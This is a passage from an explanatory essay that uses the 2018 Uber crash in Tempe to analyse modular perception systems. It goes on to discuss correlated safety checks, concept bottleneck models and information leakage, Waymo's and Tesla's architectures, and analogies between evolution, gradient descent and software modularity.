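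Uber's system gave each detected object a label, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that came with the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

Whenever a label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. A tracker calculates speed by comparing successive positions, so the system could no longer detect that the object was moving towards the car's path.

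| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
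| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The system planned 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the system held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

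A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop. The car was then about 50 metres away, travelling at 44.6 miles per hour. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped, 42 metres in all. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left.

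The system reported no sensor failures, and radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The labels were wrong throughout, since the system never classified her as a pedestrian. But the main fault was that the path predictor let an unreliable label erase or override positions that the sensors had measured repeatedly. Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough, because even when the label stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the predictor predicted that she would follow the lane. The system also had no goal for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

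The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a video. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

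Uber also used the records to test a repair. It changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The test doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions mattered, because the new version included many other changes and also got the label right.

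### When several parts are at fault

Suppose, to simplify, that the crash required both a classifier that kept changing its label and a predictor that discarded the object's past positions each time the label changed. Repairing either part would have prevented the crash, so the team responsible for each could correctly say that the other's repair would have been enough. If instead each fault alone is sufficient to cause a crash, repairing only one won't prevent it, and an engineer who tries one repair at a time will wrongly conclude that neither fault caused the crash.

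A fault is easy to trace when only one part is wrong, but much harder when several slightly wrong parts combine. Kapse warns that errors in one module can compound in later ones. With good enough records, engineers can rerun a crash with every combination of repairs, but the number of runs doubles with each suspect part, from four runs for two parts to 1,024 for ten.

A part's accuracy may also be a poor guide to the safety of the whole system. The disparity network that improved by its own measure but made detection worse is one example. Uber's predictor, which lost an object's history when its label changed, suggests another. Suppose two classifiers each label an object correctly in 40 of 50 camera frames. The first makes its ten errors in a single run, so the label changes twice, once at each end. The second makes them in scattered frames, so the label changes 20 times and the predictor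 loses the object's history ten times as often. Both classifiers are 80 per cent accurate, so a test that counts only correct labels would score them the same.

### Checks that fail together

A second check can catch errors that the first one misses. The Volvo had its own collision-warning and emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB concluded that disabling the system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

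How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. If each check misses a fraction *p* of hazards, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The next table shows the result for two checks that each miss 1 per cent of hazards.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss | Hazards missed by both, per million |
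|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 1,090 |
| 1 (same misses) | 1% | 10,000 |

If the misses fully coincide, the second check adds nothing, and the failure rate is 100 times what it would be with independent checks. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss about eleven times as likely as with independent checks. Two networks trained on the same images could easily share a weakness. If the images include hardly anyone pushing a bicycle at night, both networks may fail to recognise such a person, however different their designs.

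Testing whether the checks miss hazards independently takes a lot of data. In 1,000 test scenes with hazards, each check would miss about ten. Independent checks would usually have no misses in common, but checks whose misses have a correlation of 0.1 would also have none in common about a third of the time. Finding no shared misses in 1,000 scenes is therefore weak evidence of independence.

Sensors of different types should fail together less often than sensors of the same type. Waymo argues for combining cameras, lidar and radar because each has different strengths. For example, radar can measure speeds through fog that a camera can't see through. But the networks that interpret the sensor data may still learn from the same scenes and labels.

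A human supervisor is not an independent check either. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. As a driving system improves, the person watching it tends to pay less attention, so the person and the system may well fail at the same moment, as they did in Tempe.

### Correcting a named concept

Labels such as "bicycle" are one kind of intermediate output. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, extend the idea to a whole list of features that people can name. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, describe the two stages:

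concepts = g(image),  answer = f(concepts)

The first function, g, is usually a large network. The second, f, takes only the concepts as input, not the image, and is often just a weighted sum. A person can therefore inspect the concepts, replace a wrong one, and rerun f to get a new answer.

Suppose a model decides whether a black bird is a raven with the score

score = 3 × (wedge-shaped tail) + 2 × (thick bill) − 4

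where a positive score means "raven". For one photograph the model gives the tail a value of 0.2 and the bill a value of 1, so the score is −1.4 and the answer is no. A birdwatcher who sees that the tail is wedge-shaped changes 0.2 to 1. The score becomes 1, and the answer changes to yes.

Nobody could make such corrections in a moving car, but an engineer could make them afterwards by replaying a recorded scene, correcting one concept at a time, and seeing which correction changes the decision.

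In the simplest models, correcting one concept has no effect on the other concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) adds hidden profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. Suppose two profiles, "mostly black" and "mostly pale", are equally likely. The crown and the throat are each black with probability 0.9 in the first profile and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a person confirms that the crown is black, the probability of the first profile rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

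Park tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Simulated users corrected the concepts with the least certain predictions. Five corrections raised accuracy from 72.4 to 96.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 67.3 to 76.8 per cent in a model that treated concepts separately. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs whose concept labels came from another network. Averaged over the sequence of corrections, accuracy was 51.0 per cent with the profiles and 45.2 per cent without them.

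These corrections were always right, but a real user would sometimes make mistakes. Linking the concepts also makes them less independent. A bicycle on the road usually has a rider, so a model with such profiles might respond to the correction "bicycle" by raising the probability of "rider", which would be wrong if someone were pushing the bicycle.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

Correcting concepts works as intended only if the second stage uses each concept for what its name describes. Many models give the second stage probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, and these can carry extra information. Suppose the first stage gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both values mean that the wings are almost certainly black, but the second stage can learn to treat 0.97 as "raven", and this will not be visible in the list of concepts.

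One measure of such leakage compares what the predicted concept reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals:

leakage = (information in predicted concept − information in true concept) / information needed for the answer

or 0 if this is negative. If crows and ravens are equally common, telling them apart takes one bit of information. The true concept provides none, because both birds have black wings, while the predicted value provides the whole bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. If a person now "corrects" the value to exactly 1, they erase the hidden signal, and the answer may get worse.

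Hard models, which pass on only yes or no, allow much less leakage. Alshami and colleagues found almost none in them, but some in all the soft models, which pass on probabilities or vectors. The table compares the accuracy of their final answers with that of an ordinary network without named concepts.

| Images | Ordinary network | Soft concept models | Hard concept models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
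| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

On PartImageNet, the hard models identified 98 per cent of the concepts correctly but predicted the right class at most 10 per cent of the time. The dataset has only 40 concepts, such as parts of animals and vehicles, for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. Even a model trained on the true concepts was right about 12 per cent of the time. So the hard models failed because the list of concepts was inadequate, and measuring the accuracy of each concept could not have revealed this.

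If the true concepts support an accuracy of only about 12 per cent, a soft model that reaches 75 per cent must be getting most of its information from something other than those concepts. An auditor who read its concepts would find nearly all of them correct but would learn little about why it chose a particular class.

A model can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the image. Alshami and colleagues used heat maps to estimate which pixels had influenced each concept. By one common method, only 26 to 40 per cent of the influence on bird concepts came from the relevant part of the bird. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller, the figure was 6 or 7 per cent. Another method gave figures of up to 68 per cent for birds, so the exact values mean little, but its figures for Pascal-Part never exceeded 10 per cent. The team also tested the bird models on images with one feature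 swapped for another. The models recognised the new feature in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases, which is worse than chance. The models may have memorised which features usually occur together in each species.

Adding more concepts makes the list more complete but can defeat its purpose. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a network's vectors separate the classes, then enough random "concepts" will very probably separate them too. The number needed grows in proportion to the vectors' length. A long list can therefore support accurate answers even if its names are meaningless.

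A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. One scored 0.002, while the highest score was 0.108. The low-scoring design predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so nothing leaked through them.

### A second route around the concepts

Some designers deliberately give the second stage a side channel, a set of unnamed activations alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that practical models need something like this because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, so people are unlikely to use it.

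His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. It reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model that kept strictly to the 22 concepts. Some models with side channels stop responding to corrections, because the second stage can get everything it needs from the unnamed activations. To prevent this, he added a term to the training loss:

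loss = usual loss + λ × (error in the answer when every concept has its true value)

This trains the second stage to use correct concepts when it receives them. With a large λ, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily as simulated users corrected more concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that the two models used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two copies of the strict model trained from different starting weights. He takes this as a sign that both models use the concepts in much the same way. But many small weights can together add more to a score than a few large ones. Five concepts with weights of 3 can add at most 15, while 500 unnamed activations with weights of 0.1 can add 50. The gap in accuracy is another reason for caution, because it suggests that about a quarter of the answers were right only because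 of information outside the 22 concepts.

A more direct test is to disable the side channel and see whether the answer changes. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace its contents with values that do not depend on the image, such as values drawn from other images. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the answer stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60 per cent. (They give the margin of error in this example as 2 points either way, but the formula they cite gives about 4.)

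Debot and Marra found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Penalising the difference between the two sets of answers during training reduced this reliance and made corrections more effective. They also note that a model may need its side channel even when the concepts contain all the information it needs. For example, if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can produce it. A simple second stage, which designers choose because people can understand it, would have to get the answer from the side channel.

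### Visible objects in jointly trained cars

Driving companies face a similar choice on a larger scale. In the design that Waymo described in December 2025, one encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both a list of objects and embeddings. A second, slower encoder interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can signal that the car should take another route when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is clear. A decoder uses both encoders' outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. Training adjusts all these parts together. A separate validation layer checks the path while the car is driving.

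Waymo says that this design has "significant benefits" over both purely modular and purely end-to-end systems. In its August 2026 account, it dismisses the industry's many small models as "modular spaghetti" and also rejects a single black box. It says there that the validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them or risks a collision. These are the company's own claims, and it doesn't report in either account how often the layer catches or misses a dangerous path. Waymo also says that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the visible objects or the validation layer contribute.

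The cars run smaller models that Waymo trains to imitate larger ones. A smaller model may have lost some of the larger one's abilities, so an audit has to examine the objects that the smaller model produces.

There is also a serious case for fewer internal boundaries. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that Tesla had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". Tesla gave it up because writing human values into code proved very difficult. With hand-written planning rules, someone has to decide, for example, how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. A network can learn such compromises from human drivers. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Both companies expect simple designs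 to win eventually as they gain more data and computing power.

These are also company claims, and none is backed by a test of two systems that differ only in their architecture. Waymo accepts part of the argument. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that no one can list all the variables a good driver needs, which is why Waymo lets training determine the content of much of the information passed between its components. Dragomir Anguelov, also of Waymo, said there was no consensus yet on whether a system should have a few large components or just one. According to the newsletter, both sides probably exaggerate their differences, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

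The clearest advantage of Waymo's design for an auditor is that engineers can still test each component separately. But Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour a company with a long head start in testing.

### Do the visible objects determine the decision?

In a system like Waymo's, embeddings can carry information that bypasses the list of objects, so the list might be accurate and still have no influence on the car's path. To test whether the list affects the path, an engineer could take a recorded scene in which the car brakes for a pedestrian and remove the pedestrian first from the list and then from the embeddings.

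| Pedestrian missing from the list only | Pedestrian missing from the embeddings only | What the decision to brake depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Does not brake | The embeddings |
| Does not brake | Brakes | The list |
| Brakes | Brakes | Either one is enough |
| Does not brake | Does not brake | Both |

Engineers can easily remove an object from a list, but to remove it from an embedding they must first find the directions that represent it. They could try the methods that find subspaces after training. They could also replace the whole embedding with an average one, as Debot and Marra's test does, but an average of many scenes may not resemble any real scene, and the car might behave differently for that reason alone.

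Training can reduce this problem. The method in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches off the side channel at random during training, so the model learns to work without it and relies more on its concepts. A driving model trained this way might need its embeddings only when the list of objects was not enough. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a research driving model whose perception network outputs both hidden features and visible paths and map lines. The visible outputs are used as training signals for the planner, which encourages its plans to be consistent with them. However, a plan can be consistent with a visible output without depending on it, if the planner gets the same information from the hidden features.

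Waymo's accounts describe no test of this kind, so it is unclear from them how far the visible objects explain its cars' decisions. The validation layer can be useful either way. If the list is accurate, the layer can reject a path that runs through a listed pedestrian, regardless of how the decoder arrived at that path.

It is also unclear from the accounts whether the validation layer detects objects independently. If it relies on the same encoder as the decoder, the two can fail together. An encoder that misses a pedestrian may leave her out of both the list and the embeddings. The decoder would then plan a path through her, and the validation layer would detect no obstacle.

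## Where comparisons with evolution and step-by-step design fail

Marr extended his principle of modular design to evolution. Evolution improved eyes and brains by small changes, each of which had to be useful when it appeared. A small change to one part is seldom useful if several other parts have to change with it, so evolution could only have improved a visual system whose parts were nearly independent. The same reasoning suggests that learned perception should be modular too, because neural networks also improve by small steps, both in training and when engineers update them.

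The claim about small steps is well supported. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled a path from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to a camera eye like a fish's. They changed one property at a time by 1 per cent, such as a length or the density of protein in the lens, and required every change to sharpen the image. The whole path took 1,829 steps. If natural selection managed a change of only 0.005 per cent per generation, this would take

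1,829 × ln(1.01) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000 generations

which is a short time in the history of animals. Living species have eyes at every stage of the path, so the intermediate forms do work in nature. The rest of the argument is much weaker.

### Small steps without independent parts

The parts of Nilsson and Pelger's model eye depend on each other. For example, how much a lens sharpens the image depends on how far behind it the light-sensitive cells lie. Each step still helped, because it only had to improve the eye given the state of the other parts at the time.

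Suppose that *x* measures how sharp an animal's eyes are, *y* measures how much brain it has to process the images, and

score = x + y − 5(x − y)²

The last term is the cost of a mismatch, such as feeding a brain that the eyes cannot keep busy. Both start at zero.

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Raise *x* by 1 | −4 |
| Raise *x* by 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Raise *x* by 0.1, then *y* by 0.1 | 0.2 |
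| Raise *x* and *y* by 1 together | 2 |

A small change to one part raises the score and makes a matching change in the other part worthwhile, but a large change lowers the score. Raising one part by *s* changes the score by *s* − 5*s*², which is positive when *s* is below 0.2. If the penalty for mismatch were ten times as large, the limit would be 0.02, and the same improvement would take ten times as many steps. Dependence between parts therefore slows gradual improvement without preventing it. Marr's argument works best for problems like Simon's silent safe, where nothing improves until every part is right.

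Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) found this sort of dependence in *What if Eye...?*, which evolved the eyes of simulated animals that learned to find their way through a maze or tell food from poison. Enlarging an animal's neural network could not make up for blurred vision, and sharpening its vision beyond a certain point brought little benefit if the network stayed the same size.

Links between traits can even speed up evolution. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 in a population and a correlation of *r*. If selection favours a change in one trait while keeping the other constant, only 1 − *r*² of the variation is available, or 0.19 when *r* is 0.9, so the link greatly slows the change. But if selection favours increasing both traits equally, the variation in that direction is 1 + *r*, or 1.9, nearly twice what it would be if the traits were independent. *The modular organization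 of roe deer (Capreolus capreolus) body during ontogeny* (2018) found that more tightly linked body measurements generally meant less capacity to evolve, averaged over all directions of change. It also notes that separating two traits can either raise or lower the evolvability of the whole animal. According to *Integrated phenotypes*, a 2014 review, biologists still need more theory to predict when selection will link traits and when it will separate them.

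### A robot that evolved without modules

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, give an example in which selection produced a very successful design with no clear modules. It comes from an exercise by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in which a simulated robot collects cans scattered over a 10-by-10 grid. The robot has no memory and sees only its own square and the four next to it. Each square can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. The robot inherits one rule for each situation, such as "move north" or "pick up".

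The program began with random sets of rules and scored each robot by how well it collected cans over several trials. It then paired the best robots, joined part of one parent's list of rules to part of the other's, and changed each rule with a probability of 0.005, or about one rule per offspring. After 800 generations the best robots overtook a human-programmed robot that scored 440 points, and they eventually scored about 480.

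Some of the evolved robots would stand on a can and walk away without picking it up, which looks like a mistake but can help them find other cans. Suppose there are also cans to the west and east. If the robot picks up the middle can and goes west, it can no longer see the eastern can and does not remember it. If it leaves the middle can in place, it can see that can from the western square and use it to find its way back. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call this the marker strategy. When most of the grid was empty, the best robot followed the walls, turned inwards when it detected a can, used the marker strategy where possible, and returned to the south wall.

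Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that an engineer could not improve the robot's wall-following while leaving its marker strategy alone, because neither strategy has its own set of rules. The benefit of leaving a can behind depends on where the robot goes next, and the same 243 rules determine both whether it leaves the can and where it goes. The robot's score also collapsed when they added a few extra walls at random.

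So selection can keep improving a system whose strategies an engineer would struggle to change one at a time. However, the evidence that the robot's strategies are entangled is a close reading of its behaviour, since Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen don't report how much altering one strategy harmed the other. They also acknowledge that the networks controlling genes and metabolism in living things are usually modular. Genes act through the growth of a body, and that growth may itself favour modules, whereas the robot's rules act directly.

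The robot also faced a fixed task, and Kashtan and Alon's networks became modular only when their goals changed. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen tried changing the robot's surroundings. They started without walls, then added walls and finally random obstacles. The robots learned faster, but the population often lost its variety too early to reach the highest score on the main task.

### Organs made from borrowed parts

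In *Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977), the biologist François Jacob gave a general reason to expect untidy designs. He compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around, whereas an engineer starts with a plan and suitable materials. According to the account he cites, lungs began as pouches in the gullets of fish that swallowed air in stagnant water. Different lineages had different materials, so they reached different solutions. An octopus eye works much like a human one, but its light-sensitive cells point towards the light, while ours point away from it.

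When evolution reuses existing parts, it can make them more dependent on each other. The lens of a vertebrate eye contains transparent proteins called crystallins, some of which originally had other functions. One of them also works in the heart, muscles and brain, so a mutation that improved it for the lens could affect those organs too. Reusing a part avoids the need to evolve a new one, but it leaves the parts less independent than Marr's argument requires.

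The vertebrate eye also shows how a change in one part can alter what another part needs to do. Under water the cornea, the clear front of the eye, hardly bends light, so a fish focuses with its lens. In air the cornea can do up to 70 per cent of the focusing, so a fish's lens behind it would focus too strongly. In land vertebrates the lens became flatter and took over the finer adjustment between near and distant objects. Small changes in several parts can keep them matched throughout a transition like this, and after many such changes the parts may no longer work well without each other.

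An organ can also become indivisible by losing a part. Builders can put up a stone arch on a heap of rubble and then remove the rubble, after which the arch needs every stone. Similarly, an organ might work poorly with one part, then gain two more that each help a little. Once those two can do the job together, the original part can disappear, leaving two essential parts. Someone who saw only the finished organ might wrongly conclude that it could not have evolved gradually.

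### Gradient descent moves every weight at once

Marr's argument is even weaker for training, where strong dependence between parts is no reason to expect failure. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it makes the compensating changes that he thought were hard to arrange. In the example of eyes and brains, the gradient at the start is (1, 1), so one training step raises *x* and *y* by the same amount and the mismatch never arises.

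Training can compensate only by changing the weights it adjusts, and only for errors that the training objective measures. Marr's difficulty returns when engineers freeze a finished network and try to patch part of it. If they raise *x* by 1 and leave *y* alone, the score falls to −4, even though training would easily have raised both.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how bad the results of local changes to a trained network can be. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position as input and gave its colour as output. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

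Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout from random weights, using gradient descent, until it drew an effectively identical skull. They then varied one weight at a time in each network. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Its internal patterns were also disorganised, and the left and right sides of the skull became symmetrical only at the output.

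The two networks produced the same outputs, so no test of those outputs could have revealed the difference between them. But gradient descent may not have caused that difference. The trained network had a single fixed target, while Picbreeder's users had none and chose whichever pictures interested them. Their choices may also have favoured pictures that varied in ways people find natural. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce disorganised networks too. The can-collecting robot is consistent with this, since it was evolved for one task and ended up entangled.

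Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better with a different objective. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to reproduce another network's internal activity, and rewarded that network for activity the autoencoder could reproduce easily. This should encourage regular patterns, because they are easier to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had internal patterns that followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely than those of an ordinarily trained one. In another test, on division modulo 97, a network trained with this method needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve unfamiliar problems. But regular activity does not guarantee weights that engineers can edit separately, because separate patterns of activity can depend on the same weights.

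### Versions that have to survive

Evolution has to get from one design to another through animals that can live and reproduce. In 2006 Bridgham and colleagues reconstructed how this worked for a hormone receptor. Two mutations gave the receptor its present preference for the hormone cortisol, but either mutation alone made it unresponsive to cortisol. With one of the two, however, the receptor still responded to another hormone, so animals could carry that mutation until the other one appeared, whereas an engineer would have made both changes at once.

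Simulations relax this condition, as Tiwary and colleagues' work on lenses shows. For the first 30 generations, only the pupil size of their simulated animals could change, and the animals evolved pinhole eyes, which give a sharp but dark image. They then allowed the optical material in the eye to change shape. Image quality fell at first, because randomly shaped material was worse than a pinhole. Over the next 20 generations the material began to bulge into a crude lens, and the best animals' score eventually rose from 15 to 25. The population could not die out, because the program created new animals every generation however badly the previous ones saw.

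The simulation also made eyes easier to change because Tiwary and colleagues trained a new neural network from scratch for each animal, so a mutation in the eye never had to suit a brain adapted to the old one. This is like retraining every downstream model after each change to a depth estimator. The researchers also designed the genes for eye placement, optics and network size to mutate separately. The results are useful evidence about which eyes suit which tasks, but they cannot show that evolution separates eyes from brains.

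The next table compares the three processes.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers updating a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes in one step | Whatever happens to mutate | All the weights in training | The parts they choose |
| What guides the change | Nothing in advance; selection acts afterwards | The slope of the error | Tests, measurements and judgement |
| Which versions have to work | Every one that leaves descendants | Only the finished network | Every one they release |
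| Starting again from scratch | Impossible | Easy but sometimes expensive | Possible but rare in large systems |

Engineers can test many faulty versions of a perception system on recorded drives without putting any of them on the road, and they can return to an earlier version if a new one is worse. So they depend less than evolution does on a path where every small step is an improvement, and less on the modules that might make such a path easier to find.

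This freedom has limits. In *Engineering and evolvability* (2014), the philosopher and former programmer Brett Calcott argues that Jacob's picture of engineering does not fit software. Programmers rarely rewrite a large program. They modify inherited code without knowing what users will want next, and the result often contains useless leftovers, as an animal's body does. The same is true of many perception systems, which have to stay in service while engineers improve them. Returning to an earlier version can also be difficult. If engineers have retrained a braking model on the new depth estimates, restoring only the old depth network creates the same mismatch in reverse, so they have to restore the old braking model too.

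### Modules that are hard to see

Even if evolution favoured modules in perception, an auditor might not be able to recognise them. A module helps a lineage adapt if mutations can change one feature without spoiling the others, whether or not anyone can find the module or name what it does.

Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, describe modules of this kind, which are almost impossible to see from the connections between genes. Four genes help to divide a fruit fly embryo into segments by switching one another on and off in bands along its body. They are so densely connected that the network cannot be split into separate groups. Verd and colleagues took a mathematical model fitted to measurements from real embryos and removed one gene at a time. Between 35 and 47 per cent of the way along the embryo, the model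 did not need the gene *knirps*. It did not need *giant* between 49 and 59 per cent, or *hunchback* between 61 and 75 per cent.

The network therefore contains three overlapping circuits of three genes each. All three have the same pattern of connections but differ in connection strength and behaviour. As the embryo develops, the edges of the bands stay still near the front but drift forwards near the back. The circuit at the border between these regions is close to a tipping point, so a small change in connection strength can move the border while barely affecting features that depend on more stable circuits. Verd and colleagues argue that this explains why some features of the pattern have evolved more readily than others. Their evidence comes from removing genes in a model, but the model had already passed extensive checks against experiments.

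An auditor would find no dense clusters in this gene network, and any function they assigned to a gene would be wrong as soon as the position changed. A learned perception system could be organised in the same way. For example, one set of units could do different jobs in daylight and at night. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a 2017 review, lists as an open question in biology whether and how functional, developmental, genetic and evolutionary modules correspond to each other.

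One way round the problem is to accept Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's view that people understand a system if they can correctly predict, even with a computer's help, what would happen if part of it were different. An auditor could change each of the robot's 243 rules in turn, run the simulation, and record the effect on the score. Testing every pair of rules as well would add 243 × 242 / 2 = 29,403 combinations, even with only one alternative for each rule. That is manageable for a toy robot, but a perception network has millions of weights, and the auditor would still need to know which situations to simulate.

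### Parts without a specification

Engineers who want modular perception often have ordinary software in mind, where modules work very well. Calcott traces the modern approach to a 1972 paper by the computer scientist David Parnas, who separated a module's interface from its implementation. His example is a module that sorts words. The interface specifies that a list goes in and comes out in alphabetical order. The implementation is the sorting method, which is hidden from the rest of the program. A programmer can replace a slow method with a fast one without having to change anything else.

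Two correct sorting modules are interchangeable because the interface defines what counts as correct, and a good sorting method always meets that definition. Anyone can check the result by confirming that the words are in order and that none are missing.

Two depth networks are not interchangeable, even if they produce depth maps in the same format. Each pixel has a correct depth, but both networks sometimes get it wrong, and the interface doesn't specify what errors to expect. A downstream model trained on one network's outputs adapts to that network's errors. For labels such as "pedestrian", even the correct answer can be unclear. Engineers have to decide whether the label includes someone on a scooter or a child in a pram, and they usually convey the decision through thousands of examples instead of a rule. Embeddings have no correct answer to compare with, because their meaning depends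 entirely on what the networks that produce and use them have learned.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. If a sorting module's interface doesn't specify whether "Polish" or "polish" comes first, another program may come to rely on whichever order it gets. Calcott also points out that computers can store letters as numbers in several ways, and a sorting module written for one of them will fail if it receives another. Programmers can fix both problems by adding a sentence to the specification, but nobody can list all of a depth network's errors in a sentence.

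Engineers can instead set a tolerance. They might require every distance estimate for objects within 50 metres to be accurate to within 5 per cent. But if a car is 40 metres away, one network could estimate 42 metres and its replacement 38. Both meet the requirement, yet a braking model that had adapted to the first network would be 4 metres out with the second. The requirement protects the system only if the braking model works safely with any error up to 5 per cent. Engineers could train it on depth maps with many different errors within that limit, but this would probably make it more cautious than a model that had adapted to one network.

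### When modules are still worth having

Modules are still useful to engineers who expect to keep changing a system. Calcott distinguishes between two goals in software, making a program work now and making it easy to modify later. Programmers sometimes reorganise code without changing what it does, only to make the next change easier. Ordinary training rewards a network only for working now. If engineers also want the network to be easy to modify, they have to build that in or train for it, as Clune and colleagues did by penalising connections.

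Whether a modular design is worthwhile depends on how often the system has to change. Suppose a modular system takes 200 more working days to build, but each update takes 20 days instead of 60. Each update then saves 40 days, so it takes five updates to make up for the extra work. A camera that only ever inspects one product on one assembly line may never need that many. A driving system that has to cope with new cities, sensors and traffic laws could need five in a year.

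How well step-by-step design works also depends on whether each change falls within one module. Parnas advised programmers to divide a system according to what they expect to change, and warned against simply following the order in which the program processes its data. The classical driving pipeline follows that order, from depth to detection, tracking, prediction and planning. This works well for adding a new camera, which mainly affects the early stages. It works less well for handling electric scooters, because the detector has to recognise them, the predictor has to learn how they move, and the planner has to learn how much room to give them.
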